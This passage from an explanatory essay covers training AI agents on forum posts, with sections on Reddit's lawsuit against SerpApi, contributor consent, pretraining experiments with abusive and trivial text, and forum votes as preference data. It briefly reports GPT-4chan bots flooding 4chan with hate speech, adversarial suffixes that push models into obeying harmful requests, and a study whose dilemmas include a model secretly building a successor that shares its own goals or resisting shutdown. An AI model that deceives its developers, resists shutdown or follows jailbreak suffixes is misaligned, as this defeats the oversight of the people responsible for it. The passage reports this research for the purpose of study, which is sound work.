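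In its request for dismissal, SerpApi (2026) challenged Reddit's right to speak for its users. It argued that users hold the rights to more than 99.99% of the site's content, yet Reddit wants to be "the gatekeeper, and the toll collector". SerpApi also quoted Reddit's privacy policy, which tells users that by using the site they direct Reddit to share their posts "publicly and freely". Reddit answered in its *Plaintiff's Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026) that scraping prevents it from keeping its promises to users, especially the promise that posts they delete will really disappear.

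On July 31, 2026, the judge let most of the case go ahead. He accepted for now that getting past SearchGuard could violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against bypassing technical barriers to copyrighted work. He also accepted that Reddit might have lost licence fees. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) notes his attention to deletion, which he thought helps people talk candidly about subjects such as addiction and mental health. He dismissed a claim about tools for getting round copy protection and two state-law claims. The ruling means only that Reddit's remaining allegations would be enough if proved.

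Reddit's contracts helped its case. A California court had dismissed Google's claims against SerpApi under the same law because Google hadn't described the terms of its licences, whereas Reddit had alleged specific restrictions and duties to protect its content. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* concludes that businesses with clearly documented licences may be in a stronger position to bring such cases. A small home-repair forum run by volunteers is unlikely to have such licences.

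So far, the courts have considered users' wishes mainly where they coincide with Reddit's terms. Deleting a post gives a user some protection from licensees, at least if the licensees act on the notice. But deletion doesn't help a user who wants people to read a post but doesn't want developers to train on it. A user who wants to give a post to a university for free can't easily do that either. The user owns the post and can give permission to use it, but the university would still need Reddit's permission to collect posts in bulk, and the other people in the thread might not agree. Users are not parties to either suit, and a victory for Reddit would strengthen its power to choose who trains on their words without giving them a say.

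### Cost, volunteers and refusals

Developers object that consulting contributors would cost too much. Reddit alone has more than 100 million daily users, and many people who wrote older posts have abandoned their accounts. Developers probably couldn't get individual permission for old public text at any reasonable price.

Supporters can reply that asking is easy when a company already has a relationship with the writer. ScatterLab could have asked users a plain question in its two apps. A developer could also ask a sample of users about the selection rules instead of asking everyone about every post. The answers of 1,000 randomly chosen users would usually be within about three percentage points of what all users would have said, however large the platform. That accuracy depends on the chosen users answering, and many wouldn't.

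One objection is that volunteers are unrepresentative, as OpenAssistant's probably were. People with strong views and plenty of free time are the most likely to take part, and an organised group could fill a consultation with its members as easily as it could a forum. Developers can recruit people to match the population, as the Community Alignment project did in five countries, and can pay those who couldn't otherwise spare the time. They can also publish who took part, so that outsiders know whose views are missing. The usual alternative is for a company's own staff to decide, and they are even less representative.

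A representative panel can still outvote a minority on questions that mostly affect that minority, such as whether to keep posts containing a slur that its members use among themselves. Supporters could propose giving the minority the final say on such questions, but someone would then have to decide who belongs to it, and members who left the platform because of harassment would be hard to include.

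The most serious practical objection is that refusals would reduce the amount of data. The table shows by how much, assuming that people write equally long messages and refuse independently of each other. The third column gives the rise in B/D^0.28, the term in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula that depends on the amount of text. The last column is for threads with five authors, like the tenant's.

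| People who refuse | Text kept | Rise in B/D^0.28 | Five-author threads kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 1.4% | 77% |
| 10% | 90% | 3.0% | 59% |
| 20% | 80% | 6.4% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 21% | 3% |

Letting contributors refuse removes little text unless many do so, and developers routinely discard more with their own filters. Refusals damage conversations much more. If one person in ten refuses, about two-fifths of threads with five authors lose at least one of them, and a model may see answers without the question. For a developer who wants to teach turn-taking, these gaps would become a problem long before a shortage of text.

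Refusal rates will also vary with what people write about. Suppose that support groups make up 5% of a collection, and that 60% of people there refuse, compared with 10% elsewhere. The collection shrinks by only an eighth, but the support groups' share of it falls from 5% to 2.3%. An agent trained on the rest would learn from fewer examples of people comforting each other, even though every refusal was reasonable. Audits have found that filters can skew a collection in the same way, but here the people concerned would have made the choice themselves.

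The effect of giving contributors a say depends largely on how developers treat people who don't answer. If silence counts as consent, as it does for X posts and for many chats with commercial agents, few people are likely to opt out, partly because many never find the setting. Requiring people to opt in may leave a developer with a small and unusual group of enthusiasts. As a compromise, supporters could require explicit consent for private chats and let people opt out for public posts. The South Korean ruling is consistent with requiring consent for private chats.

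People could also use a veto for censorship. A politician might withdraw an embarrassing post, or a company might persuade its employees to withdraw complaints about it. Letting people withdraw only their own words could limit this, since replies and quotations by others would stay in. A forum's members could also decide together whether to offer whole threads, which would keep conversations intact but override members who disagreed.

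A refusal is easier to honor before training than after. A developer who learns that the tenant has deleted the question can easily remove it from a dataset, but can't easily remove what a trained model has already learned from it. Deletion notices, such as those Reddit requires its licensees to receive, therefore protect contributors more from future models than from existing ones. Asking before training would avoid that problem, but only for people the developer can still reach.

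## Does abusive or trivial text make a finished agent worse?

In June 2022, the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan, a version of the open language model GPT-J that he had trained further on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, written between 2016 and 2019. The Gradient (2022) reports that many of the board's users frequently express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views, and that the model learned to write many kinds of hate speech. Kilcher then used it to run bots on the board. They wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, and other users realised that a bot was involved because it posted so often. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, soon blocked access, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,400 times.

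Kilcher said GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-3 because it scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. But on the multiple-choice version, GPT-4chan, GPT-3 and GPT-J all scored below the 22.6% expected from random guessing. GPT-4chan scored 22.5%. The Gradient suggests that the extra training probably made the model forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly, and that training it on random strings would have raised its score further. In another version of the test, models write their own answers, and a true but irrelevant answer counts as truthful. That may have helped GPT-4chan, which often ignored the question. Kilcher argued that he had meant to show that the test was flawed.

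GPT-4chan shows that a model can become abusive if it is trained on abusive text last. Supporters of open text want to train a model on abusive text early and teach it to be polite afterwards. Kilcher did no post-training after the 4chan posts, so GPT-4chan doesn't test their method.

### 4chan posts in pretraining

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that method more directly in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, which has about one billion parameters, from scratch on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages from Common Crawl. They added 4chan posts in steps of 5%, from none to 25% of the text. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so the posts added to the clean text instead of replacing it, and the total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

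The 4chan posts did little harm to the models' general knowledge. After equal amounts of training, scores on the MMLU exam questions rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20% 4chan text, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. All these scores are low, since guessing would give 25%. The models also became better at recognising toxic text as the share of 4chan posts grew.

The team had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two tests, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and used the Perspective API to score the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. To make the models less toxic, they tried instructing them to be respectful, ordinary post-training with example replies or preference data, and steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. In steering, a program finds the direction in that activity that best separates toxic from harmless text, then pushes the activity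 away from the toxic side. The team steered 30 of the model's 384 attention heads, the parts that pass information between words.

The table compares the clean model with the one trained on text that was 10% 4chan posts. A higher loss on ordinary web text means the treatment damaged the model's general ability.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
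|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Example replies | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference data | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

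The 4chan posts made the untreated model more toxic, but with each treatment, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment.

Strong steering produced the most striking result, a ToxiGen score of 2.6 for the 4chan model against 19.8 for the clean one, but it also left the 4chan model with the highest loss, 3.23. This means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 4%, compared with 7% before steering. The figure for the strongly steered clean model was nearly 6%. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean one, because they led to similar losses, 2.85 and 2.88. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

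The preference results are better evidence for developers, who routinely use preference data and rarely steer their models like this. After preference training, the two models had almost the same loss, but the 4chan model was far less toxic on both tests. After training on example replies, the difference in toxicity was under three points. This may be because example replies only show a model what to write, while preference pairs contrast a better reply with a worse one. A model that already distinguishes toxic from harmless text may learn more from that contrast.

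At least for a small model trained on a lot of abusive text, the preference results fit Meta's claim that light filtering reduced the number of safety examples Llama 2 needed.

### How abusive text might help

Li and colleagues propose that a model which has read a lot of abuse forms a cleaner internal representation of toxicity. Language models seem to represent many concepts as directions in an internal space. They have more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The team define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

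E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j other than i

Here v_i and v_j are the directions of the two concepts, each with length 1. If the entanglement is 0, a developer can change one concept without affecting the others. If it is 1, two concepts share a direction and can't be separated.

Suppose a model was trained on so little abusive text that its toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with its politics direction. Pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity would also move it 8 units along the politics direction, and it might write badly about elections. With an overlap of 0.3, the same push would move it only 3 units along the politics direction.

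The team first tested the idea on a tiny model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. Some patterns were rare in its training data and had high entanglement. As the team added more examples of these patterns, their entanglement fell towards the average for the others.

In the Olmo models, the team tested how well simple classifiers could detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head. Classifiers were more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan text than on the clean model, but only by about one percentage point on average. The difference was more noticeable among the heads where classifiers were most accurate, which are the ones that steering uses. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the team measured entanglement only in the tiny model.

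Under steering, toxicity was lowest with 10% 4chan text and rose with larger shares, though it stayed below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues call a 25% share exaggerated and don't recommend it. They also attacked some of the models with nonsense suffixes that a program had optimised to make them obey harmful requests. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model with 10% 4chan text and 46% against the clean one. The difference, 15 requests out of 200, could easily be due to chance.

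They also tested two earlier methods that label abuse instead of deleting it. These methods attach a toxicity score or a short description to text during pretraining, then ask the model for non-toxic text. They reduced toxicity on ToxiGen to 22.0 and 19.0, from 41.4 for the clean model without treatment, but had little effect on RealToxicityPrompts. Labels had helped DialoGPT less, perhaps because they were added late in its training.

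### Popular posts and "brain rot"

A developer might worry that a model will learn nothing useful from millions of posts like the joke in the radiator thread, even though the joke isn't abusive. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, asked whether such text actively harms a model. "Brain rot" is a popular term for what trivial online content supposedly does to people.

The experiment started with four finished agents: Llama 3 8B and three Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. Each agent received more next-word training on posts from Twitter, now X, followed by training on 5,000 example replies to restore its ability to follow instructions. Each set of posts contained about 1.2 million tokens, roughly as much text as ten novels, and training went through it three times.

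The team defined junk first by engagement and then by quality. Under the engagement definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. For quality, the team used GPT-4o mini to classify posts by content. It labeled conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam and boasts about exotic holidays as junk, and factual or thoughtful posts as good. Its labels matched those of three researchers 76% of the time.

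Training on short, popular posts did the most damage. On hard school science questions, with step-by-step reasoning, Llama scored 72.1 after training on the control posts and 57.2 after training on the junk. The other three models lost between 4 and 7 points in the same comparison, so Llama was unusually sensitive. When the junk was chosen for low quality rather than for being short and popular, Llama's score fell from 76.6 to 67.7. Replacing a fifth of the low-quality posts with good ones raised its score to 77.6.

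The control posts were an extreme choice too, because few people write long posts that nobody likes or answers. Xing and colleagues therefore also trained Llama on the same number of tokens from random posts and from C4 web pages. The risk score in the table measures how far the model complied with harmful requests, so lower is better.

| Text used for the extra training | Science questions | Finding information in long texts | Risk score |
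|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long posts with no engagement | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

On the science questions, ordinary web pages did about half as much damage as the junk, so much of the loss came from giving a finished agent more next-word training and then doing little to repair it. Short, popular posts were still clearly the worst choice, but random posts did nearly as much damage to safety and to the handling of long texts. The result for random posts matters more in practice because a developer who collects posts without filtering gets something like the random sample.

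### Popularity or length?

The engagement definition combines two properties, length and popularity. Short posts could harm a model simply because they are short, especially on a test that requires reading long texts. Xing and colleagues therefore selected posts by length alone and then by popularity alone. The figures below are the differences between Llama trained on junk posts and Llama trained on control posts.

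| Posts selected by | Science questions | Long texts | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Popularity | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Both | −14.9 | −18.7 | +20.8 |

Popularity mattered more for reasoning, and length mattered more for long texts and safety. The model never saw how many likes a post had, so the effect of popularity must come from differences in what popular and ignored posts contain. Many popular posts probably come from famous people, or lack the context that made them popular. The short, popular posts were also more negative in tone than the controls, but only slightly more toxic (an average classifier score of 0.052 against 0.031). The experiment therefore mostly tests trivial text and provides little evidence about abusive text.

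After training on short, popular posts, Llama got 501 of 1,172 science questions wrong, and in three-quarters of these cases it answered without reasoning first. After training on posts selected only for being short, it got 402 wrong and skipped the reasoning in 30% of them. Llama had apparently learned to reply as people do on X, without setting out the steps of an argument.

If skipping its reasoning were only a habit, a reminder might fix it. The team had GPT-4o mini point out what was wrong with Llama's reasoning and asked Llama to try again. After six rounds, Llama skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model did. But GPT-4o mini also supplied some facts and logic, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of Llama's own ability had survived. When Llama had to criticise its own answers instead, it made more mistakes than before.

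Further training repaired only part of the damage. After 50,000 example replies, Llama was still 17.3 points below the original model on the science questions and 9 points below it on long texts. Training on clean web pages helped even less, which isn't surprising, since the same kind of training had lowered the original model's scores. Xing and colleagues conclude that the harm is deeply internalised. But there may also have been too little retraining, because 50,000 general examples are far fewer than developers use to turn a pretrained model into an agent.

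The team also gave the models personality questionnaires, but the results are less convincing. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on the junk, but it also rose to 39.7 after training on the control posts. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored below 3 after training on either set.

A larger model, Llama 3 70B, also got worse. It lost 5 points on the hard science questions, this time answered without step-by-step reasoning, while the 8B model had lost 6. But the team compared the larger model only with its original version, so some of its loss may again have come from the extra training.

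### Removing harmful text or rewriting it

Unlike these two experiments, *Safety Pretraining* tested ways to turn bad text into something better, and measured each step. The researchers trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on web text that they had scored for safety from 0 (safest) to 5. All the models then received the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests.

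At that point the models all looked safe, obeying almost no harmful requests. The team then trained them a little further on school mathematics problems, as a customer might to build a tutor. This undid much of the safety training, and the models now differed in how often they obeyed harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests obeyed |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
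| As above, plus rewritten versions of moderately unsafe text | 33.6% |
| As above, plus refusals based on the most harmful text | 25.1% |
| As above, plus lessons on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. The team's explanation resembles the one that Li and colleagues give for 4chan posts, which is that a model never trained on harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. But the model that complied with only 20.0% of the requests wasn't trained on the original harmful text either. It learned about harm from explanations and refusals, so a model may need to learn about abuse, but not necessarily from the original text.

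Labels reduced the figure further. The team inserted a warning tag into unsafe text during pretraining. When the finished model wrote a reply, a program discarded the drafts that the model predicted were most likely to lead to the tag. With all these measures, the model complied with 8.4% of harmful requests, compared with around 30% when they introduced the tag only in post-training. This is further evidence that labels work best when training includes them from the start.

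In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same methods to study timing. They trained four models on 600 billion tokens each, introducing the rewritten text, refusals and tagged text at the beginning, after 20% of the training, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model read only safe text. Before post-training, the model that only ever read safe text was the least safe when it wrote in the ordinary way. Starting after 20% or 60% gave the best results, and after the mathematics training 20% was best. But when a program used the tags to choose between drafts, starting at the beginning was better.

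The models that started on the special material earlier also trained on more of it in total, so they differed in both timing and amount. But the models that trained on the most weren't always the safest, so amount can't fully explain the differences in safety. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn more deeply about safety once it has learned the basics of language.

### Stories about how AI behaves

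Text that describes AI agents could affect how an agent trained on it behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn from discussions and stories about AI, many of which feature machines that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

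They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of dilemmas with two possible actions. In one example, the model could build a successor that shared its developers' goals or one that secretly shared its own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before post-training.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
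| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, unlike in *Safety Pretraining*, but adding good examples helped much more. All four models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with text about good AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text.

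After post-training, the model trained on extra stories of bad AI chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as for the 4chan posts, that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to correct. But when they added the stories only near the end of pretraining, they found that the harm could persist after post-training.

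The dilemmas are very different from rudeness on a home-repair forum, and choosing between two written options is easier than behaving well in a long conversation. But if good examples help more than filtering, a developer might spend less effort on deleting every reply like the insult to the tenant and more on adding conversations in which an agent responds well to insults.

### Why filters remove knowledge better than manners

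Filtering works for some purposes. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every pretraining document that a blocklist flagged, about 8% of the total. The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, had little knowledge of the subject but did as well as an unfiltered model on general tests. They also withstood attempts to teach them the missing material, for up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected only by post-training could withstand.

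O'Brien and colleagues noticed that their success seemed to conflict with the results on toxicity. They speculate that precise knowledge, such as how a virus spreads, comes from a small number of documents, and that a model can't work it out if a developer removes those documents. Toxicity and obedience are tendencies that don't depend on any particular fact. A model can learn what contempt sounds like from novels, court reports and political arguments, and can write an insult using only ordinary words.

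The clean model in the 4chan experiment supports this view. It was trained on no 4chan posts, and C4's developers had filtered out much of the toxic text, yet it scored 41.4 for toxicity on ToxiGen before any treatment. Leaving out the most abusive forum lowered the score by only about 8 points compared with the 10% model. Filtering makes an untreated model less rude, but it can't remove the model's ability to produce rude text.

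The filtered models could still use dangerous information removed from their training data if it appeared in the conversation, for example in search results. Similarly, an agent that never saw a certain slur in training could repeat it after a user typed it, as Tay repeated what users dictated.

### Reconciling the results

The experiments disagree less than their titles suggest, because the researchers added bad text at different stages. Kilcher and the brain rot team trained existing models on it with little or no correction afterwards, and the models got worse. In the 4chan experiment, the researchers added the bad text first and corrected the model later, and it ended up less toxic than the clean one. The stories about bad AI did less lasting harm when they were spread throughout pretraining than when they came near the end. A developer therefore has more reason to filter text for continual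 pretraining than for the start of pretraining, and should repeat the full post-training after updating an agent with new posts.

The experiments differed just as much in how much abusive or trivial text they used. In the brain rot experiment, Llama scored 71.2 on the science questions when a fifth of the posts were short and popular, barely below the 72.1 with none. The score dropped to 69.3 when half the posts were junk and to 57.2 when all were. In the 4chan experiment, 5% abusive text gave roughly half the benefit of 10% under preference training. Meta estimated that only about 0.2% of Llama 2's English documents were toxic, and no one has shown that so little abuse would help. A developer who keeps ordinary web text unfiltered may therefore see neither the benefit nor the harm found in these experiments.

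The effects of timing and concentration are also hard to separate. Tice and colleagues added stories in the last 1% of training, where they made up half of the text. These stories may have had more effect because they were recent or because they were concentrated.

Labels make it safer to keep bad text if they are present from early in pretraining. Labeling user-generated content also takes little extra work, since developers who filter it already have to score each post for toxicity.

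The researchers also measured different things. A model can become less toxic but worse at reasoning, as probably happened to the 4chan model under strong steering. The brain rot results are mainly about reasoning and long texts, while *Safety Pretraining* measured whether models obeyed harmful requests. That test doesn't measure politeness, so a model would pass even if it insulted the user while refusing to explain how to pick a neighbour's lock. None of the experiments measured how an agent treats an ordinary user, such as the tenant, over a long conversation.

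For small models, abusive text in pretraining need not make the finished agent ruder, and preference training can make including it an advantage. Trivial text is a greater danger to an agent's reasoning, mainly when a developer adds a lot of it late in training. It is much less clear whether either result holds for the largest agents. Mohri and colleagues found that junk text harms bigger models less, but they measured how well the models predict text, not how they behave.

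### The missing experiment

To settle this question, a developer would have to train a large model from scratch several times on the same web text, varying only the user-generated content. The developer could keep, remove or label abusive posts, and keep or remove trivial ones, which makes six versions. The amounts of abusive and trivial text should match those in a real crawl. Every version would then get the same full post-training, with millions of examples and preferences.

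The tests should cover reasoning, recognizing abuse, and long conversations with rude, upset and joking users. The developer should then train each agent further on harmless material such as mathematics and repeat the tests, because *Safety Pretraining* showed that models can look equally safe until they have had this further training. Late exposure would take less computing to study, since the developer could add the same posts to copies of a nearly finished model.

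Nobody outside the largest companies is likely to repeat the experiment at a larger scale, because it would take too much computing time. Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, would need about 2 million hours. Training all six versions twice, to allow for chance, would take 24 million hours.

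If the agents that had read unlabelled abuse were as polite as the others after all this training, and better at recognising abuse, developers would have little reason to filter insults out of pretraining data. If they became abusive again after a few hours of training on mathematics, supporters of filtering would be right that early habits last.

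## Do votes and moderation show what an agent should say?

Even if a model can be trained on insults early on without lasting harm, the developer still has to show it which replies are better. Forum votes are easy to collect as evidence of this, but people upvote for many reasons. Those who upvoted the explanation in the radiator thread may have known it was correct, tried it, liked the clear writing, or just seen it near the top of the page. The joke presumably got its 41 votes because people found it funny.

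*The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2025) analysed 11 million posts from 100 subreddits to find out which kinds of writing Reddit readers reward, adjusting for the author's reputation, the time of posting and the community. Clear, readable writing raised the odds of a high score by about 40% for each standard deviation. Posts that invited broad discussion had about 43% higher odds than narrow requests for help, while toxic language lowered the odds by only about 5%. Other differences between posts, such as whether their claims were true, could still explain some of these results, and the study covered only opening posts, not replies. But it suggests that a developer who picks threads by the score of the opening post will tend to miss people like the tenant, who only want something fixed.

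Goyal and colleagues also read the communities' written rules. Most dealt with civility and formatting, and none explained how to write in the style that readers rewarded. Moderation and votes therefore provide different information. Moderators who enforce such rules remove rude or wrongly formatted replies, but a reply that follows every rule can still be useless to the tenant.

### How early votes affect later ones

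A high score could mean that a comment is good, or that its first few votes persuaded later readers to vote the same way. Taylor (2013) points out in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that only an experiment can separate these explanations, because good comments also attract early votes.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran such an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit, which they could not name. MIT News reports that they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. Some comments received one artificial upvote, some one artificial downvote, and the rest served as a comparison. The next person to see an artificially upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. An artificial downvote attracted further downvotes, but it also prompted other readers to correct it with upvotes,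 and the two effects cancelled out.

The effect of the upvote also depended on the topic. According to MIT News, it raised later ratings in politics, culture and society, and business, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news. An early upvote may therefore influence later votes less on a technical forum than on a political one, though the experiment didn't include a forum about home repair.

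Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit and got different results. An artificial upvote raised the final scores of posts by 11% on average but had no clear effect on the average score of comments. An artificial downvote lowered the scores of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%. One likely reason for the difference is that Reddit ranked comments by score, while the site in the earlier experiment ordered them by time. A downvoted comment on Reddit moves down the page, where fewer people see it and can correct the vote.

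The figures for comments are less reliable than those for posts. The program should have put about a third of the comments in each group, but the groups ranged from 28,952 to 35,704 comments, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The paper also gives two totals for the comments, 128,316 and 96,486. If the researchers lost track of more comments in one group than in another, the groups may no longer have been comparable.

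Early luck matters most when two replies have similar scores. Suppose two equally good replies would each have ended with 40 votes, but one gets a lucky early upvote and ends with 50. A developer who treats any lead as a preference will record a false preference. The Stanford dataset's rule on posting times won't always prevent this. Requiring the preferred reply to have at least twice as many votes would exclude this pair, but not every such error, since the 25% gain is an average and some comments probably gained much more.

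### Communities with different preferences

If a developer combines votes from communities that want different things, the votes can be misleading training data even when early luck hasn't skewed them. For example, r/AskHistorians and r/History get similar questions, but only r/AskHistorians expects detailed academic answers with sources.

Suppose that 80% of readers on one forum prefer reply A to reply B, and 80% on another prefer B to A. If each forum supplies half of the comparisons, A wins 50% of them overall. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the replies' scores is

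r_A − r_B = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the proportion of comparisons that A wins. With p at 0.5 the difference is zero, so the model learns no preference, although both forums had a clear one. If the first forum supplies three-quarters of the comparisons, p is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The model then learns a weaker version of the larger forum's taste and applies it to everyone.

In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) proposed telling the model which community each preference came from. They collected about 1.4 million pairs of comments from 187 subreddits, using the Stanford rule on posting times and requiring the preferred comment to have at least twice as many votes as the other. During training, they put the subreddit's name in front of each question. The model therefore learns p(y | x, r), the probability of a reply y given a question x and a community r, rather than p(y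 | x). Anyone using the finished model can put a subreddit's name before a question to get a reply suited to that subreddit.

They trained one version of Llama 2 7B with subreddit names and another without them. GPT-4 then judged which model's reply would receive more upvotes in a given subreddit. They also compared the first model's replies under the right subreddit name with its replies under a wrong one. The table's last two columns show how often GPT-4 preferred the reply described. The first two show how accurately separate scoring models, trained with and without the names, picked the more popular of two real comments.

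| Subject | Accuracy without names | Accuracy with names | Right name beats no name | Wrong name beats right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

The subreddit names helped the models write replies but hardly helped them choose between existing comments. This may be because both comments in a pair came from the same subreddit and shared its style, whereas a model writing a new reply has to select a style. The wrong name did the most harm in politics, where communities differ most in their values.

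People preferred the replies written with the subreddit's name in 46.5% of comparisons and those written without it in 37.1%, and called the rest ties. The advantage was largest on r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, but the results for history were mixed. Some judges weren't members of the community and had only browsed it for a few minutes to see what got upvotes.

Both the people and GPT-4 were guessing which reply would be more popular, so the experiment doesn't show that the popular reply was better. Like density-guided response optimization, the method can copy a community's misinformation as well as its manners. Kumar and colleagues warn that their method could reinforce echo chambers and exclude members who disagree with the majority. A tenant who asks an agent about a radiator hasn't posted on any forum, so the developer must also decide which community's taste applies, or ask the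 tenant.

### What bystanders reward

On support forums, most voters aren't the person who needs help. Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026), in *LLUMI*, tested votes in an extreme case, r/SuicideWatch, where people in crisis seek support from strangers. The researchers wanted to help volunteers write better replies, not to replace them. They trained Mistral 7B, a small model that could already follow instructions, in three stages:

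1. They gave it 42,503 example replies, taken from the highest-scoring comments on each post.
2. They trained it on 4,390 preference pairs. Some pairs set a high-scoring comment against a low-scoring one, and others set a high-scoring comment against a reply that the model had written after the first stage.
3. They had paid participants rate replies for readability, empathy, connection, practical guidance and safety, and turned the ratings into 675 further pairs.

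Participants rated the model's replies after the second stage and again, with different posts, after the third. Each time they also rated comments from Reddit and replies by GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Model trained on votes | GPT-5 nano, same test | Model after training on ratings | GPT-5 nano, same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 4.36 | 4.27 | 4.41 | 4.34 |
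| Connection | 3.98 | 3.87 | 4.06 | 3.97 |
| Practical guidance | 4.04 | 4.39 | 4.24 | 4.32 |
| Safety | 4.47 | 4.52 | 4.49 | 4.59 |

The ratings mainly improved practical guidance, where the model's gap to GPT-5 nano shrank from 0.35 to 0.08. On the other qualities, the model gained no more than GPT-5 nano did between the two tests, so its small gains may reflect different posts or more generous participants. The replies also became more repetitive, and their average length grew from 239 to 331 words. Longer replies have more room for advice, which could explain part of the improvement in practical guidance.

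In both tests, the model scored far higher than the Reddit comments, which averaged 2.93 for empathy in the first. These scores don't show how much the model learned from votes, because participants never rated Mistral without the extra training. The model's formality suggests that it may not have learned much of the community's manner. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Reddit comments averaged 0.53 and the model trained on votes averaged 0.98. The third stage may have moved the model further from the community, since many of the pairs used in that stage probably taught it to prefer a machine's reply to a person's comment.

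Kim and colleagues warn that upvotes may reflect popularity, or "what feels good to bystanders", more than what helps the person in distress. They recommend combining votes with direct ratings and expert review. The ratings in their study came from paid participants, who were also bystanders, and they didn't measure whether the replies helped anyone in distress.

### When an agent can't follow the norm

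In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) compared written and unwritten norms in five subreddits for people recovering from opioid use. The written rules included respecting anonymity, combating stigma and not prescribing treatment. To find unwritten norms, experts compared the highest- and lowest-scoring comments on 50 posts, and the researchers added norms from 61 earlier papers.

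Popular comments were hopeful and free of judgement, and many described the writer's own recovery. Unpopular ones were often discouraging, very short or rambling. Readers also tended to give low scores to comments that advised quitting opioids abruptly or replacing prescribed medication with other substances. So votes on these forums carried some information about a comment's safety as well as its kindness. But the researchers chose posts whose comments had very different scores, so the sample can't show how reliable votes are on an ordinary post.

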